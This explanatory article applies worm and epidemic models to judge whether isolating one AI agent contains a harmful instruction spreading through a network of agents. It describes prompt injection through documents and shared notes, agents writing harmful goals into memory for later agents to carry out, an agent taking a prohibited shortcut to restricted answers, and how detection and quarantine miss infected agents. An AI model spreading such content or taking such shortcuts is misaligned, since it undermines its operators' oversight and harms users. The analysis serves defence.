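# Whether isolating one AI agent contains a problem that has spread through a network of agents

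## What quarantining an agent stops, and what it leaves in place

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software, usually called a harness, that lets it act. The model only reads and writes text. The harness turns some of that text into actions and feeds the results back to the model, repeating this loop until the task ends. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that agents now read files, call tools, browse the web, edit state and coordinate with other agents in this way. The model's context is everything it can see at a given moment, including its instructions, the conversation and the results of its earlier actions.

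A network of agents is any set of agents in which the output of one can reach another. Developers build many such networks on purpose. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, documentation for people who build on the company's Claude models, describes a lead agent that delegates work to others, with up to 25 agent threads open at a time. Each agent keeps its own conversation history, but they share a sandbox (the closed-off environment in which they run code), a filesystem and stored credentials. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a lead agent that runs an investigation while others search deployment history, error logs, metrics and support tickets. Anthropic also offers agent teams whose members message one another directly.

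Other networks form by accident. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents, including some where each agent was supposed to work alone. In one of them, they started a small service inside one agent's container and read it from another's, because both containers were on the same default network. The researchers supplied the address, so the test shows that a path existed, but not whether an agent would have found it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) concerns an even looser connection, in which assistants operated by different people never communicate, but harmful content travels in the documents that people share.

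When one agent in a network goes wrong, the usual first response is to quarantine it by cutting its links to everything else. This acts only on that agent, so how much it achieves depends on how much of the problem has already spread elsewhere.

### What counts as an infection

Here, an agent is infected when it has taken up a harmful instruction, a false belief or an unsafe strategy and can pass it on. Infections can start without an attacker, but attackers cause some through prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in a web page, email or document and an agent that reads the text follows them.

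Accidental errors also spread between agents. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a group of agents looking for the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. Code correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. In the model set out in *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), a factual error can persist, fade or grow as it passes from agent to agent.

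Unsafe strategies can also start inside the network, which Wu and colleagues call accidental mutation. For example, an agent on a legitimate task might decide to obtain restricted answers instead of solving the problem. This may be very unlikely in any single decision, but a large population of agents makes a great many decisions. One occurrence may be enough for the strategy to spread, because an agent that would rarely invent a prohibited shortcut may still follow one from another agent if it looks like established work.

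The origin of an infection affects how hard it is to find. Many defences look for content from untrusted outside sources. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) studied agents that wrote harmful goals into their own memory for a later agent to carry out. They point out that checking the origin of a memory note does little good when a trusted agent wrote it.

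An agent can read harmful content without becoming infected. Wu and colleagues classify agents as susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered. An exposed agent has received the unsafe material but has not acted on it or passed it along, and it may still refuse. In their account, the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, stay the same throughout, and the infection is in the text of contexts, messages and files. Because it is text, it can be removed without retraining, but it also copies easily.

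### Four places an agent's state can go

A harmful instruction spreads most directly through messages between agents. When an infected agent sends one, the text stays in the recipient's conversation history, and isolating the sender doesn't remove it. The recipient may then forward the text or summarise it, and the summary can keep the harmful instruction while dropping any sign of where it came from. In Anthropic's system, a subagent keeps everything from its previous turns until someone archives its thread, so the copy can remain there for a while before it has any effect.

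An agent can also write to its private memory and configuration files, where an infection can persist after the agent's context is cleared. AAIF's *Agent memory*, a guide from an industry foundation, defines agent memory as information or execution state that persists beyond a single model call and that the agent can use later. This covers saved conversations, files of standing instructions and checkpoints of half-finished work. An agent that starts with an empty context tomorrow may begin by loading today's notes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews a worm that spreads through configuration files, which requires files the agent can write to and a channel to its peers. For an infection to spread through memory, according to the same paper, the system must accept the harmful entry, an agent must later retrieve it, and that agent must have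 enough authority for the result to matter.

Shared stores, such as a common filesystem, database, wiki or memory, keep what one agent writes and let other agents read it, even after the first agent has stopped running. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes memory stores that outlive any single session and stay in sync across all the sessions that share them. Agents can write to these stores by default, and the page warns that a successful prompt injection could plant malicious content in a store, which later sessions would then read as trusted memory.

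The last group is tools, skills and credentials. A skill is a reusable set of instructions or code that agents load when a task needs it, so an agent that edits a shared skill changes the behaviour of every agent that loads it afterwards. Tools can also carry content. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) covers poisoned text that agents pass to external tools as arguments. Credentials hold no instructions, but if an infected agent has copied a password or access token into a file, anyone who reads the file can use it, even after the agent has been isolated.

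### Five responses called quarantine

People use "quarantine" or "isolation" to mean at least five different things. The survey by Jing and colleagues adds a sixth, in which isolation means designing a system to keep user input, tool results and messages from other agents separate from the start. The five below are steps an operator can take after something has gone wrong.

Strictly speaking, quarantining an agent means stopping it from messaging other agents, writing to shared stores and calling tools. The operator may leave the agent's own state untouched. A platform's limits can delay the quarantine. Anthropic's *Session operations* explains that a developer can replace an agent's tools partway through a session only while the session is idle, so a running agent has to be interrupted first. A developer also can't detach a memory store from a running session, so cutting off the agent's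 access to the store means removing its file tools or ending the session.

Resetting an agent returns it to an earlier or empty state and clears its context. This removes the infection if the context held the only copy. If the infection is also in the agent's memory, it returns when the reset agent loads that memory. Wu and colleagues' model allows for reinfection, since recovery gives no lasting immunity and a reset agent becomes susceptible again.

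Cleaning means finding and removing the harmful content in memory, files and configuration. Good records make this much easier. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which agent and session each memory came from. Developers can delete an entry or restore an earlier version, but apart from recent versions, the platform guarantees to keep old ones for only 30 days. The log doesn't identify harmful entries, and it covers only the memory store. When Das and colleagues took the memory tool away, agents put their goals in ordinary files.

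Revoking credentials ends the agent's access to outside services. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, in *artificial intelligence insufficient security incident response*, treats this as a separate step from disabling an agent's tools. The steps should be separate because a copied token keeps working after the tool that used it is disabled. Where agents share credentials, as in Anthropic's multi-agent sessions, revoking them also ends the healthy agents' access.

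Stopping the whole network halts every agent, infected or not. This gives time to respond, but it also stops all legitimate work. It requires one operator to control every agent, which is not the case for the independent assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. It also removes nothing from the stores, so any infected content in them will still be there when the agents restart.

### A worked example

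Suppose agents A, B and C work for the same company and share a folder of notes. At minute 0, A reads a document with a hidden instruction and starts following it. At minute 2, A writes a note in the shared folder that repeats the instruction as if it were team policy. At minute 5, B and C read the note and start following the instruction too. At minute 10, the operator notices that A is misbehaving and cuts all its links.

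Isolating agent A stops it from sending more messages, writing more notes and taking more actions through its tools. If A was the only agent with access to the payroll system, for example, stopping its actions there may matter most.

But the note is still in the folder, and a fourth agent, D, may read it at minute 12. B and C are still running with the instruction in their contexts, and they may have saved it to their own memories or sent it on in the five minutes since they read it. The original document is also still in place, so any agent that opens it can restart the sequence without A. The other four responses leave different gaps.

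| Response at minute 10 | What it changes | What can still spread the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cut A's links | A can no longer write, send or act | The note, the document, B and C |
| Reset A | A's context no longer holds the instruction | The note, the document, B and C; A too, if it rereads either text |
| Clean A's memory and the shared folder | Later readers of the folder find nothing harmful | The document, B and C; A too, if its context still holds the instruction |
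| Revoke A's credentials | A loses access to outside services | The note, the document, B and C; A too, through the shared folder |
| Stop all agents | Nothing acts or spreads for now | The note, the document and any saved memories, after a restart |

Timing matters as much as the choice of response. Before minute 2, isolating A would have protected B and C from anything A had learned. A wrote the note at minute 2, and no other agent was infected until minute 5. Between those times, isolating A alone would have achieved very little because the note was already in place, but also deleting the note would have saved both B and C. After minute 5, the operator has to deal with B and C directly.

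### The first detected agent may not be the source

The operator in the example was lucky to notice A first. Suppose instead that A's behaviour looks normal and that, at minute 8, B deletes some files it shouldn't have. The alarm identifies B, so the operator isolates B while A and C keep running.

This is a realistic worry, because an error often becomes visible some way downstream of its origin. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) reports a simulation of a chain of four agents (a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator) in which the researchers contaminated only the planner. Anything harmful that appeared at the validator must have come from another agent through messages, tool calls or shared state, but an operator watching only the final output would suspect the validator.

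Tracing a failure back to its source is hard even with a full record. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for finding the decisive error in a failed run, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the task, on two sets of logs totaling 184. The best methods named the responsible agent in 74% of cases in one set and 69% in the other, compared with 12% and 29% for random guessing. They found the exact step in only 33% and 50%. These were ordinary task failures, and the methods had the complete log of a finished run. An operator handling an incident while the agents were still working would probably do worse.

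Tracing a compromise back to its source may also lead to something other than an agent. *PropGuard* (2026), a defence for multi-agent systems, classifies the source of an agent's compromise as a message, a tool, the agent's memory, or the agent itself. If the source is a memory entry, the session that wrote it may have ended weeks ago, leaving no first agent to isolate.

### How fast is fast enough

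The reproduction number, R, a term from epidemiology, is the average number of other agents that one infected agent infects. An outbreak tends to grow when R is above 1 and to die out when it is below 1. In the example, A infected two agents, B and C. If each newly infected agent also infected two, there would be four more infections, then eight.

The generation interval is the time from an agent's infection to an infection it causes. The containment delay is the time from an agent's infection to its isolation, including the time needed for detection. For A, the generation interval was five minutes and the containment delay was ten, so A had already infected B and C when the operator acted. Suspecting the wrong agent first lengthens the delay, because A is still not isolated while the operator deals with B.

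With direct messages, a shorter containment delay lowers R because an isolated agent sends nothing more. But a note in a shared folder can still infect agents after its author is isolated. When D reads A's note at minute 12 and adopts the instruction, A has caused a third infection two minutes after its own isolation. The count can keep rising for as long as the note stays in the folder.

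## Worm models and the speed that quarantine needs

Two decades before AI agents existed, computer security researchers analyzed the race between infection and isolation by studying worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer over a network without a person's help. Every copy of a simple worm behaves the same way and its traffic is easy to count, so worms are the simplest case for calculating how fast quarantine has to be.

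The standard example is Code Red, a worm that spread among Microsoft web servers on July 19, 2001. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) reports that it reached almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. Each infected machine, or host, picked internet addresses at random and tried to break into any machine it found there.

### Growth before anyone responds

Let I be the number of infected hosts and N the number of vulnerable ones. Let b be the number of others that one infected host infects per hour at the start, when almost every vulnerable host is still clean. Later on, some attempts land on hosts that already have the worm, so only a share 1 − I/N of them adds a new infection. This gives the logistic equation:

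dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N)

Early in an outbreak I/N is close to zero, so the bracket is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dI/dt = bI. With one host infected at the start, the solution is exponential growth, I = e^(bt). Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted the full equation to the hourly rate of Code Red probes arriving at one site and found b to be about 1.8 per hour. At that rate the number of infected hosts doubles about every 23 minutes.

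For a fixed b, N does not affect this early growth. It affects only how long the growth can last, and only slightly, because the time to infect a large share of the hosts is roughly (1/b) ln N. Shakkottai and Srikant, in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, put this time at about seven hours for Code Red.

Suppose someone isolates only the first infected host after an hour. By then e^1.8, or about six, hosts have the worm, so five others remain infected. After two hours the total is about 37, and isolating the first leaves 36. The remaining hosts keep spreading the worm at the same rate as before, so isolating the first host after one hour sets the outbreak back by about six minutes, and doing so after two hours sets it back by less than one.

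These are averages, and real outbreaks vary because a worm that happens to find a few vulnerable hosts early stays ahead. When Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red 100 times, it infected an average of 55% of vulnerable hosts within four hours, and no more than 80% in 95% of the runs. They based the rest of their results on the fast outbreaks, arguing that a defence designed for the average case would fail regularly.

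### Isolating every infected host

A better policy is to isolate every infected host at a fixed delay d after its infection. A host that spreads the worm at rate b for a time d infects about bd others, so bd is the reproduction number R. The outbreak shrinks if bd is below 1, which requires d to be shorter than 1/b. For Code Red, 1/b is about 33 minutes.

Ganesh, Gunawardena and colleagues derived a more general version in *Efficient quarantining of scanning worms* (2006), in which the delay varies from host to host. Whether the outbreak grows then depends on the mean delay, so a few slow detections can offset the benefit of many fast ones. If a defence isolates 90% of hosts after ten minutes and the rest after five hours, the mean delay is 39 minutes and Code Red continues to grow.

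Their equations also give how large an outbreak gets below the threshold and how fast it spreads above it. They give the following results for Code Red with a fixed delay.

| Delay before each host's isolation | R | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.6 | Dies out after 2.5 hosts on average, including the first |
| 30 minutes | 0.9 | Dies out after 10 hosts on average |
| 40 minutes | 1.2 | Doubles every 74 minutes |
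| 60 minutes | 1.8 | Doubles every 32 minutes |
| No isolation | No fixed limit | Doubles every 23 minutes |

A defence that narrowly misses the threshold slows the worm but doesn't stop it. With a delay of 40 minutes, the outbreak takes more than three times as long to double as it would with no isolation. With a delay of an hour, most of that benefit is gone.

The permitted delay also depends on the number of vulnerable targets, because b does. Code Red switched itself off at midnight on July 19 and started again on August 1. By then, according to Staniford and colleagues, owners had apparently fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines, and b had fallen to about 0.7. That raises the permitted delay from 33 minutes to 86. Agents that are harder to infect would also lower b and give an operator more time.

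### Blocking infected hosts or blocking the worm's content

Moore and colleagues compared two ways of containing Code Red. With address blacklisting, every host drops all traffic from addresses known to be infected. With content filtering, every host drops traffic that matches a known signature of the worm, whoever sent it. In a network of agents, blacklisting corresponds to isolating infected agents, and filtering corresponds to blocking the messages, files and memory entries that carry the harmful content.

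The simulation had 360,000 vulnerable hosts, and each infected host sent ten probes a second. The reaction time, which varied between simulations, included detecting an infection, telling every other host about it and activating the block. A defence counted as completely effective if it held the worm to 1% of vulnerable hosts for 24 hours in 95% of runs.

Blacklisting achieved this with any reaction time under 20 minutes, and filtering with up to two hours. The 20-minute limit is again 1/b. At ten probes a second across 2^32 possible addresses, 360,000 of them vulnerable, b is 3.0 per hour. Staniford and colleagues fitted a lower value, 1.8, to observed traffic, which gives a longer limit of 33 minutes.

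Filtering allows more time than blacklisting because the delay occurs only once. Under blacklisting, each newly infected host can spread the worm for 20 minutes before it is blocked. With a filter, the first detection yields a signature that stops every copy, so the outcome depends only on how far the worm has spread by then. In the logistic equation with b at 3.0, an average outbreak takes about 2.7 hours to reach 1% of the hosts, and a fast one takes less.

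Faster worms leave less time for both responses. At 100 probes a second, blacklisting had to start within 3 minutes, or filtering within 18, to hold the infection to 10% of hosts. At 1,000 probes a second, even filtering had to start within about 2 minutes, which is too little time for a person to make the decision.

The advantage of filtering also depends on every copy of the worm looking the same. Moore and colleagues note that if each copy differed, every infected host might need its own signature, and filtering would then do no better than blacklisting. This seriously limits filtering for agents, which constantly reword what they read. In the earlier example, agent A turned a hidden instruction into a note about team policy, and a filter looking for the original wording would have missed the note.

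Rewording can also weaken an attack. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the attack text degraded as assistants summarised it, so the researchers built another version in which each assistant sends its documents to an outside service that inserts a fresh copy. A filter can look for that copy or the service's address, since both stay the same. A false belief or an unsafe strategy that spreads without an attacker may have no fixed text or address to look for.

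Quarantine also depends on coverage, and all the results above assume that every host takes part. In a more realistic simulation, Moore and colleagues placed filters at the edges of customer networks or inside large internet service providers, with a two-hour reaction time. Filters at 75% of customer networks still let Code Red reach more than a quarter of vulnerable hosts within a day. Filters at the 40 largest providers kept it below 5%, because most traffic passes through them. But against a worm sending 100 probes a second, filters at the 100 largest providers could not hold the infection below 18% however quickly they reacted, because the worm still spread through the 0.3% of paths between hosts that they did not cover.

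For agents, this suggests putting a filter where most traffic passes, such as a central message router, instead of in many individual agents. It also suggests that one unfiltered folder could matter a great deal if the infection spreads quickly.

### Rate limits

The permitted delay is 1/b, so halving the infection rate doubles the time available. Williamson, in *Throttling Viruses*, proposed slowing infection by limiting how often a machine can contact machines it hasn't contacted recently. An infected machine tries to reach as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one makes fewer connections, mostly to the same machines.

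Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built such a limiter. It let a machine connect freely to the five machines it had contacted most recently and queued attempts to reach any others, releasing one destination a second. It would cut Code Red's ten probes a second to one, reducing b from 1.8 to 0.18 per hour and lengthening the permitted delay from 33 minutes to about five and a half hours.

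The throttle also used the queue to detect worms. Once the queue held 100 waiting connections, the throttle blocked all further attempts. In tests, this stopped Nimda, another worm from 2001, in a quarter of a second, after it had made one connection. A test worm making 20 attempts a second was stopped after 5.4 seconds, having made five connections.

Ganesh and colleagues showed how to combine the two effects by multiplying the reduced infection rate by the time until the block. For Code Red, the queue would fill in about 11 seconds, and about 11 probes would get out in that time. Only one address in 12,000 was vulnerable, so R would be around 0.001.

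That calculation holds only if every machine has a throttle. On a test network of 16 machines, Twycross and Williamson found that Nimda took just over 20 minutes to infect every machine when none had a throttle. Throttling a quarter or half of the machines didn't slow the worm. With three-quarters throttled, Nimda reached only about half of the machines in the same time, and with all of them throttled it didn't spread. Jamil and Chen, in *Effectiveness of Rate Control in Slowing Down Worm Epidemics*, used a model with separate communities of hosts and also found that rate control works only with sufficient coverage.

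A slow worm can avoid the block by sending slightly less than one probe a second, so that the queue never fills. With the settings that Moore and colleagues used, the number of hosts infected by such a worm would still double about every 2.3 hours. In simulations that Ganesh and colleagues ran with traffic from a corporate network of 600 hosts, a slow worm could infect a significant fraction of the hosts when each host judged only its own behaviour. Pooling evidence from many hosts limited the spread further.

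This kind of throttle would probably do little inside a team of agents. An agent with five regular colleagues could send them any number of infected messages, because none of those colleagues would count as new. Ganesh and colleagues left out worms that take their targets from a machine's own address lists, which they considered extremely hard to distinguish from normal activity. An infected agent that writes to its usual colleagues poses much the same difficulty. Limiting all messages, or all writes to shared stores, would still reduce b, but it would slow legitimate work by the same amount.

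The extra time is useful only if the response can keep up with the spread. Shakkottai and Srikant modelled the distribution of patches that both remove a worm and close the hole it used. With a fixed number of servers sending out patches, a worm like Code Red still infected about 200,000 hosts, and clearing them took about 25 hours. When each patched host passed the patch on at twice the worm's rate, infections peaked at around 1,000 and the outbreak ended in about five hours. An operator who inspects and cleans agents one at a time is limited in the same way as the fixed servers.

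### Isolating on suspicion

Quarantining hosts within minutes means isolating them before anyone is sure they are infected, so some will be healthy. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2003), in *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense*, proposed keeping each quarantine short to limit the disruption from false alarms. Their system isolates a host as soon as its behaviour looks suspicious and releases it after a fixed time, even if nobody has inspected it. The detector can then be more sensitive, because a false alarm interrupts a healthy host only briefly.

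The simulated worm was about as fast as Slammer, which spread worldwide in minutes in January 2003. The detector took an average of 5 seconds to flag an infected host, and each quarantine lasted 10 seconds. Infected hosts therefore spent about two-thirds of their time in isolation, which cut the worm's growth rate to a third and lengthened its doubling time from about 10 seconds to 30. A healthy host had two false alarms a day, which isolated it for a total of 20 seconds.

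The worm still eventually infected nearly every host. With b at about 0.07 per second, a host that spreads for 5 seconds infects only 0.35 others, so permanent isolation at the same speed would have ended the outbreak. It continued because hosts were still infected when they were automatically released from quarantine.

Zou and colleagues also considered what happens when staff remove the worm from hosts at a steady rate. Short quarantines then raise the number of vulnerable hosts the worm needs to spread, by a factor of about 2.8 in their simulation. That increase wasn't enough to prevent an outbreak, but it could be enough against a slower worm or with faster cleaning. For agents, short automatic isolation could be a reasonable first step if someone resets or cleans the agent before its release.

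### When detection misses some agents

The calculations so far assume that the defence finds every infected host eventually. Suppose instead that it catches only a share p of infected agents. A caught agent has already caused a share f of its expected infections by the time of its isolation, while a missed agent causes all of them. The average number of infections per agent is then (1 − p)R + pfR, which simplifies to:

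R(1 − p(1 − f))

Isolation contains a worm only if each infected agent infects fewer than one other on average. If that average would be R without isolation, then p(1 − f), the share of all transmission that isolation prevents, must be greater than 1 − 1/R. Experiments with AI assistants gave an R of 1.66, which means isolation has to prevent at least 40% of transmission. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects an R of 4.2 for agents that each contact five others and infect 84% of them, which raises the requirement to 76%.

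Better detection can make up for slower isolation, and vice versa, but only up to a point. The table gives the largest share of transmission that can happen before isolation if the outbreak is still to shrink.

| Share of infected agents caught | R = 1.66 | R = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | Containment is impossible |
| 80% | 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 56% | 15% |
| 100% | 60% | 24% |

With R at 4.2, a detector that misses a quarter of infected agents can't contain the outbreak, even if it isolates the rest instantly. One that misses a fifth can, but only if it isolates the rest almost immediately. With R at 1.66, isolating half of the infected agents early is enough.

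Epidemiologists reached the same result for human diseases. *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19* reports that, after the SARS epidemic of 2002–2003, researchers identified three quantities that determine whether an outbreak can be controlled: the reproduction number (R), the generation time, and the share of transmission that happens before symptoms. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* derives the bottom row of the table. If more than 1/R of transmission comes from people without clear symptoms, isolating everyone who has symptoms fails, even if the isolation is perfect and immediate.

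An infected agent that works normally for a while before doing anything alarming is like a patient who has no symptoms yet. The important factor is whether it infects others before or after it becomes noticeable. In the earlier example, f was 1 because agent A had infected both B and C before anyone noticed it.

To find f in practice, an operator would need to know how infectiousness changes over time. *A renewal equation model to assess roles and limitations of contact tracing* gives the general method, which sums the infections expected at each moment after an individual's own infection, weighted by the chance that the individual is still undiagnosed. For Code Red the rate was constant, so waiting twice as long allowed twice as many infections. An agent that sends one summary to its whole team at the end of a task may infect nobody for an hour and then everybody at once. Isolating it prevents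 all of those infections if done before the summary is sent, but may prevent none if done a minute later.

When isolating detected cases isn't enough, public health officials usually trace and quarantine their contacts. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* reviews a COVID-19 model in which isolation and tracing together stopped outbreaks with R above 2.5 if less than 1% of transmission came before symptoms. Isolating cases alone was unlikely to control outbreaks within three months. The equivalent for agents is to suspend those that recently received something from the detected agent, without waiting for them to misbehave.

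### The chance that an outbreak dies out by itself

An R above 1 doesn't guarantee a large outbreak. Suppose an operator isolates the first infected agent after it has infected three others, then does nothing more. Those three might, by chance, infect no other agents, and the outbreak would end.

The chance that an infection dies out can be calculated with a branching process, which treats each infected agent as the start of an independent chain of infections. Let q be the probability that a chain starting from one agent eventually dies out. If that agent infects m others, all m of their chains must die out too, which has probability q^m. So q must equal the average of q^m over the possible values of m, which gives a single equation for q. *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks* sets out this argument.

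The chance that the outbreak ends by itself depends on how evenly agents spread the infection. If all agents are equally infectious and differ only by luck, the number that each one infects follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance q that a single chain dies out satisfies q = e^(−R(1 − q)). With R = 1.66, q is about 0.33. All three chains have to die out, so the chance that the whole outbreak ends is 0.33³, or about 4%.

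Some agents may be much more infectious than others. Epidemiologists usually model such variation by replacing the Poisson distribution with a negative binomial, which has an additional parameter, the dispersion k. *Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data* explains that a lower k means infectiousness varies more between individuals. The equation for q, the probability that a chain dies out, becomes q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k), which *Quantifying the future risk of dengue under climate change in Japan* uses to estimate whether a single imported case will lead to an outbreak. With R unchanged and k = 0.79, q rises to 0.64, and the chance that all three chains die out rises to about 26%.

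The average infected agent infects 1.66 others whether spread is uneven or follows the Poisson assumption. But with uneven spread, about 41% of infected agents infect nobody, compared with 19% under the Poisson assumption, and a few agents infect many others. An outbreak that hasn't yet reached one of those highly infectious agents has a fair chance of ending early.

Even so, with a 26% chance of success, isolating only the first agent fails about three times in four. The chance falls with every further infection. It would have been 64% if the operator had acted when only one other agent was infected, and it would be 7% with six others infected. With R at 4.2 and even spread, an outbreak from a single agent dies out less than 2% of the time.

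### Who can reach whom

The logistic equation assumes uniform mixing, meaning that every infected host is equally likely to reach every vulnerable one. This was nearly true of Code Red. Staniford and colleagues found that the equation was a reasonable first approximation of the observed traffic, even though it ignored firewalls, patching and differences between machines. Others suggested modelling the outbreak on the uneven structure of the internet, in which a few machines have very many links. A contributor to the Security Incidents mailing list objected that this structure was irrelevant because every vulnerable server could attack every other one directly.

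The assumption no longer held a few weeks later for Code Red II, a different worm that used the same security hole. It chose seven out of eight of its targets from addresses near its own. Staniford and colleagues noted that this let the worm spread quickly inside a company once it had passed the firewall, and that it was much harder to model.

In *Global Spread of Infectious Diseases*, Hsu and Zee (2003) model a population divided into regions, each with its own rate of spread and with weaker links between regions. A region that can suppress the infection by itself still receives a steady supply of cases from one that can't. They suggest that computer networks behind firewalls have the same form, with infections spreading rapidly inside each network and slowly between networks.

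Most networks of agents are probably unlike the one Code Red spread through, because agents exchange much more with their own team than with anyone else. The average R, the number of others each infected agent infects, can then be misleading. In a network of ten equally large teams that rarely communicate, suppose R is 0.5 in nine teams and 3 in the tenth. An outbreak in the tenth team will grow until it runs out of agents to infect, and meanwhile it can spread to the other teams, even though the average R of 0.75 suggests that any outbreak will die out.

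For networks like these, researchers replace the single number R with a table, or matrix, of how many infections each agent or group causes in each of the others. The network's reproduction number is the matrix's spectral radius, its largest eigenvalue by absolute value. This is the factor by which infections multiply each generation once they are concentrated in the parts of the network where they spread best. In the example of the ten teams, it is about 3.

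*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) applies this to a false claim spreading among agents. If every link carries a fixed amount of traffic, R is proportional to the spectral radius of the network. When all agents have the same number of links, the spectral radius equals that number, but a hub raises it above the average. For example, if one agent exchanges messages with 16 others that don't contact each other, the average agent has fewer than two links but the spectral radius is 4. Isolating the hub stops all further spread by message, while isolating any other agent barely changes R.

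Niu and colleagues show that if each agent divides a fixed communication budget among its contacts, R doesn't depend on the number of links, because adding links means each one carries less. They also note that links let agents compare answers. In their example, an agent whose sources are each right 65% of the time needs 16 neighbours to reach 90% accuracy by majority vote. If the infection spreads easily enough, no network can be both that accurate and safe from outbreaks.

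Their simulations also show that the threshold is not sharp in small networks. With 32 agents and R at 0.64, which should mean that outbreaks die out, 4.6% of runs still reached at least seven agents. With R at 1.20, 19.6% did. They then gave a false claim to one of six agents running Grok 4.3. That agent directly infected an average of 0.67 others when each agent had two links, 1.33 with four links and 1.67 with five. In every case, a third of the agents that received the claim adopted it, so the increase came entirely from the additional links.

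*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) models an outbreak among AI trading agents as a branching process in which each infected agent reaches a fixed number of others and infects each with a certain probability. A shared forum is the extreme case, because every post reaches every other agent. Using published success rates for prompt injection, the paper calculates that even the most resistant model it considers passes the threshold once there are more than ten agents. If a design change makes agents ten times harder to infect but also lets each one reach ten times as many others, each infected agent still infects the same number on average.

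An operator can reduce R in several ways because these quantities multiply together. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* writes each entry of the matrix as the product of five factors: how often one agent contacts another, how long it stays active, and the probabilities that the harmful content arrives, takes effect and persists. The first two are b and d in the worm models. Cutting message links reduces the contact rate, detecting agents and revoking their credentials shortens the active period, and blocking carriers makes delivery less likely. Halving any two factors reduces R to a quarter.

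The same paper warns that real groups of agents break the assumptions behind the threshold, because they share software and credentials, their links change, and defenders respond. Wu and colleagues similarly say that R has to be estimated for each deployment and can't be taken from a benchmark of how often a model follows a harmful instruction. The limits of 20 and 33 minutes therefore apply to Code Red, but the method of finding the limit carries over to agents.

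The matrix can also include things that aren't agents. *Local Reproduction Numbers for Analysis and Optimal Mitigation of Epidemic Processes* (2026) calculates reproduction numbers for a network with a layer of individuals and a layer of infrastructure, either of which can be the source of an infection. In a network of agents, a shared folder would belong in the infrastructure layer.

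## Models that include shared memory and files

The worm models include only infections that pass directly from one host to another, so they leave out carriers such as the note that agent A wrote in the shared folder. Cholera is similar because it spreads both from person to person and through water that infected people have contaminated. *Model distinguishability and inference robustness in mechanisms of cholera transmission* (2016) builds on a model with a fast, direct route between people and a slow route through bacteria in the water. Both routes count towards the disease's reproduction number.

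### Counting infections that pass through files

Suppose an infected agent infects r others by message. It also writes the harmful content into w files, and each file goes on to infect m readers. The files cause wm infections between them, so the reproduction number is:

R = r + wm

If r = 1, w = 3 and m = 2, the agent causes one infection by message and six through files, so R is 7. Preventing half of each agent's output would lower R to 3.5, which is still above 1. An operator who saw only the messages would put R at 1 and might expect the same measure to end the outbreak.

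If the operator isolates each agent early enough to prevent 80% of its output, counting both messages and files, R falls to 1.4 and the outbreak still grows. Preventing 90% lowers R to 0.7. An operator who can't act that quickly can also delete or block the files. If this prevents half of the later readings, each file infects one reader instead of two. Combined with isolation that prevents 80% of output, this lowers R to 0.2 × (1 + 3 × 1), or 0.8.

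| Output prevented by isolation | R with files left in place | R with half of later readings prevented | R with 90% of later readings prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

If the files are left in place, isolation has to prevent 86% of output to bring R below 1. Preventing half of the later file readings lowers that requirement to 75%, and preventing 90% lowers it to 38%. Removing files alone can't contain this outbreak, because messages by themselves keep R at 1.

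These figures count infected agents and treat files as a step in transmission between them. A model could also count each contaminated file as an infection. Brouwer (2022), in *Why the Spectral Radius?*, illustrates the choice with mosquito-borne diseases. Counting infected mosquitoes as well as infected humans gives the square root of the R found by counting humans alone, so the two values are always on the same side of 1.

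The same holds for files. If files count as infections, R is the positive solution of R² = rR + wm, which is 3 in the example instead of 7. Isolation that prevents 80% of output reduces R to 1.2 instead of 1.4, and preventing 90% reduces it to 0.83 instead of 0.7. Two studies can therefore report different values of R for the same network and still reach the same conclusion about whether an outbreak will grow.

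*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) counts both steps in a model of a different problem, in which AI models train on text that other AI models wrote and then add more of it to the shared supply. Contamination can spread between models only through the data, so enough cleaning of either the data or the models brings R below 1. The rate of finding and removing contaminated data had the most influence on R, although Wang describes the calibration as illustrative. The same reasoning would apply to agents that communicate only through files. If they also send messages, as in the example above, cleaning the files may not be enough.

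### Files that outlast the agents that wrote them

The number of readers that a file infects, m, depends on how long the file stays available. In Brouwer's model of a waterborne disease, R is the amount of pathogen that a person sheds, multiplied by how long the pathogen survives and how many infections it causes per day. Unlike a pathogen, a file has no natural lifespan. A file that infects one new reader a day has an m of 2 if someone deletes it after two days, and 30 if it stays for a month.

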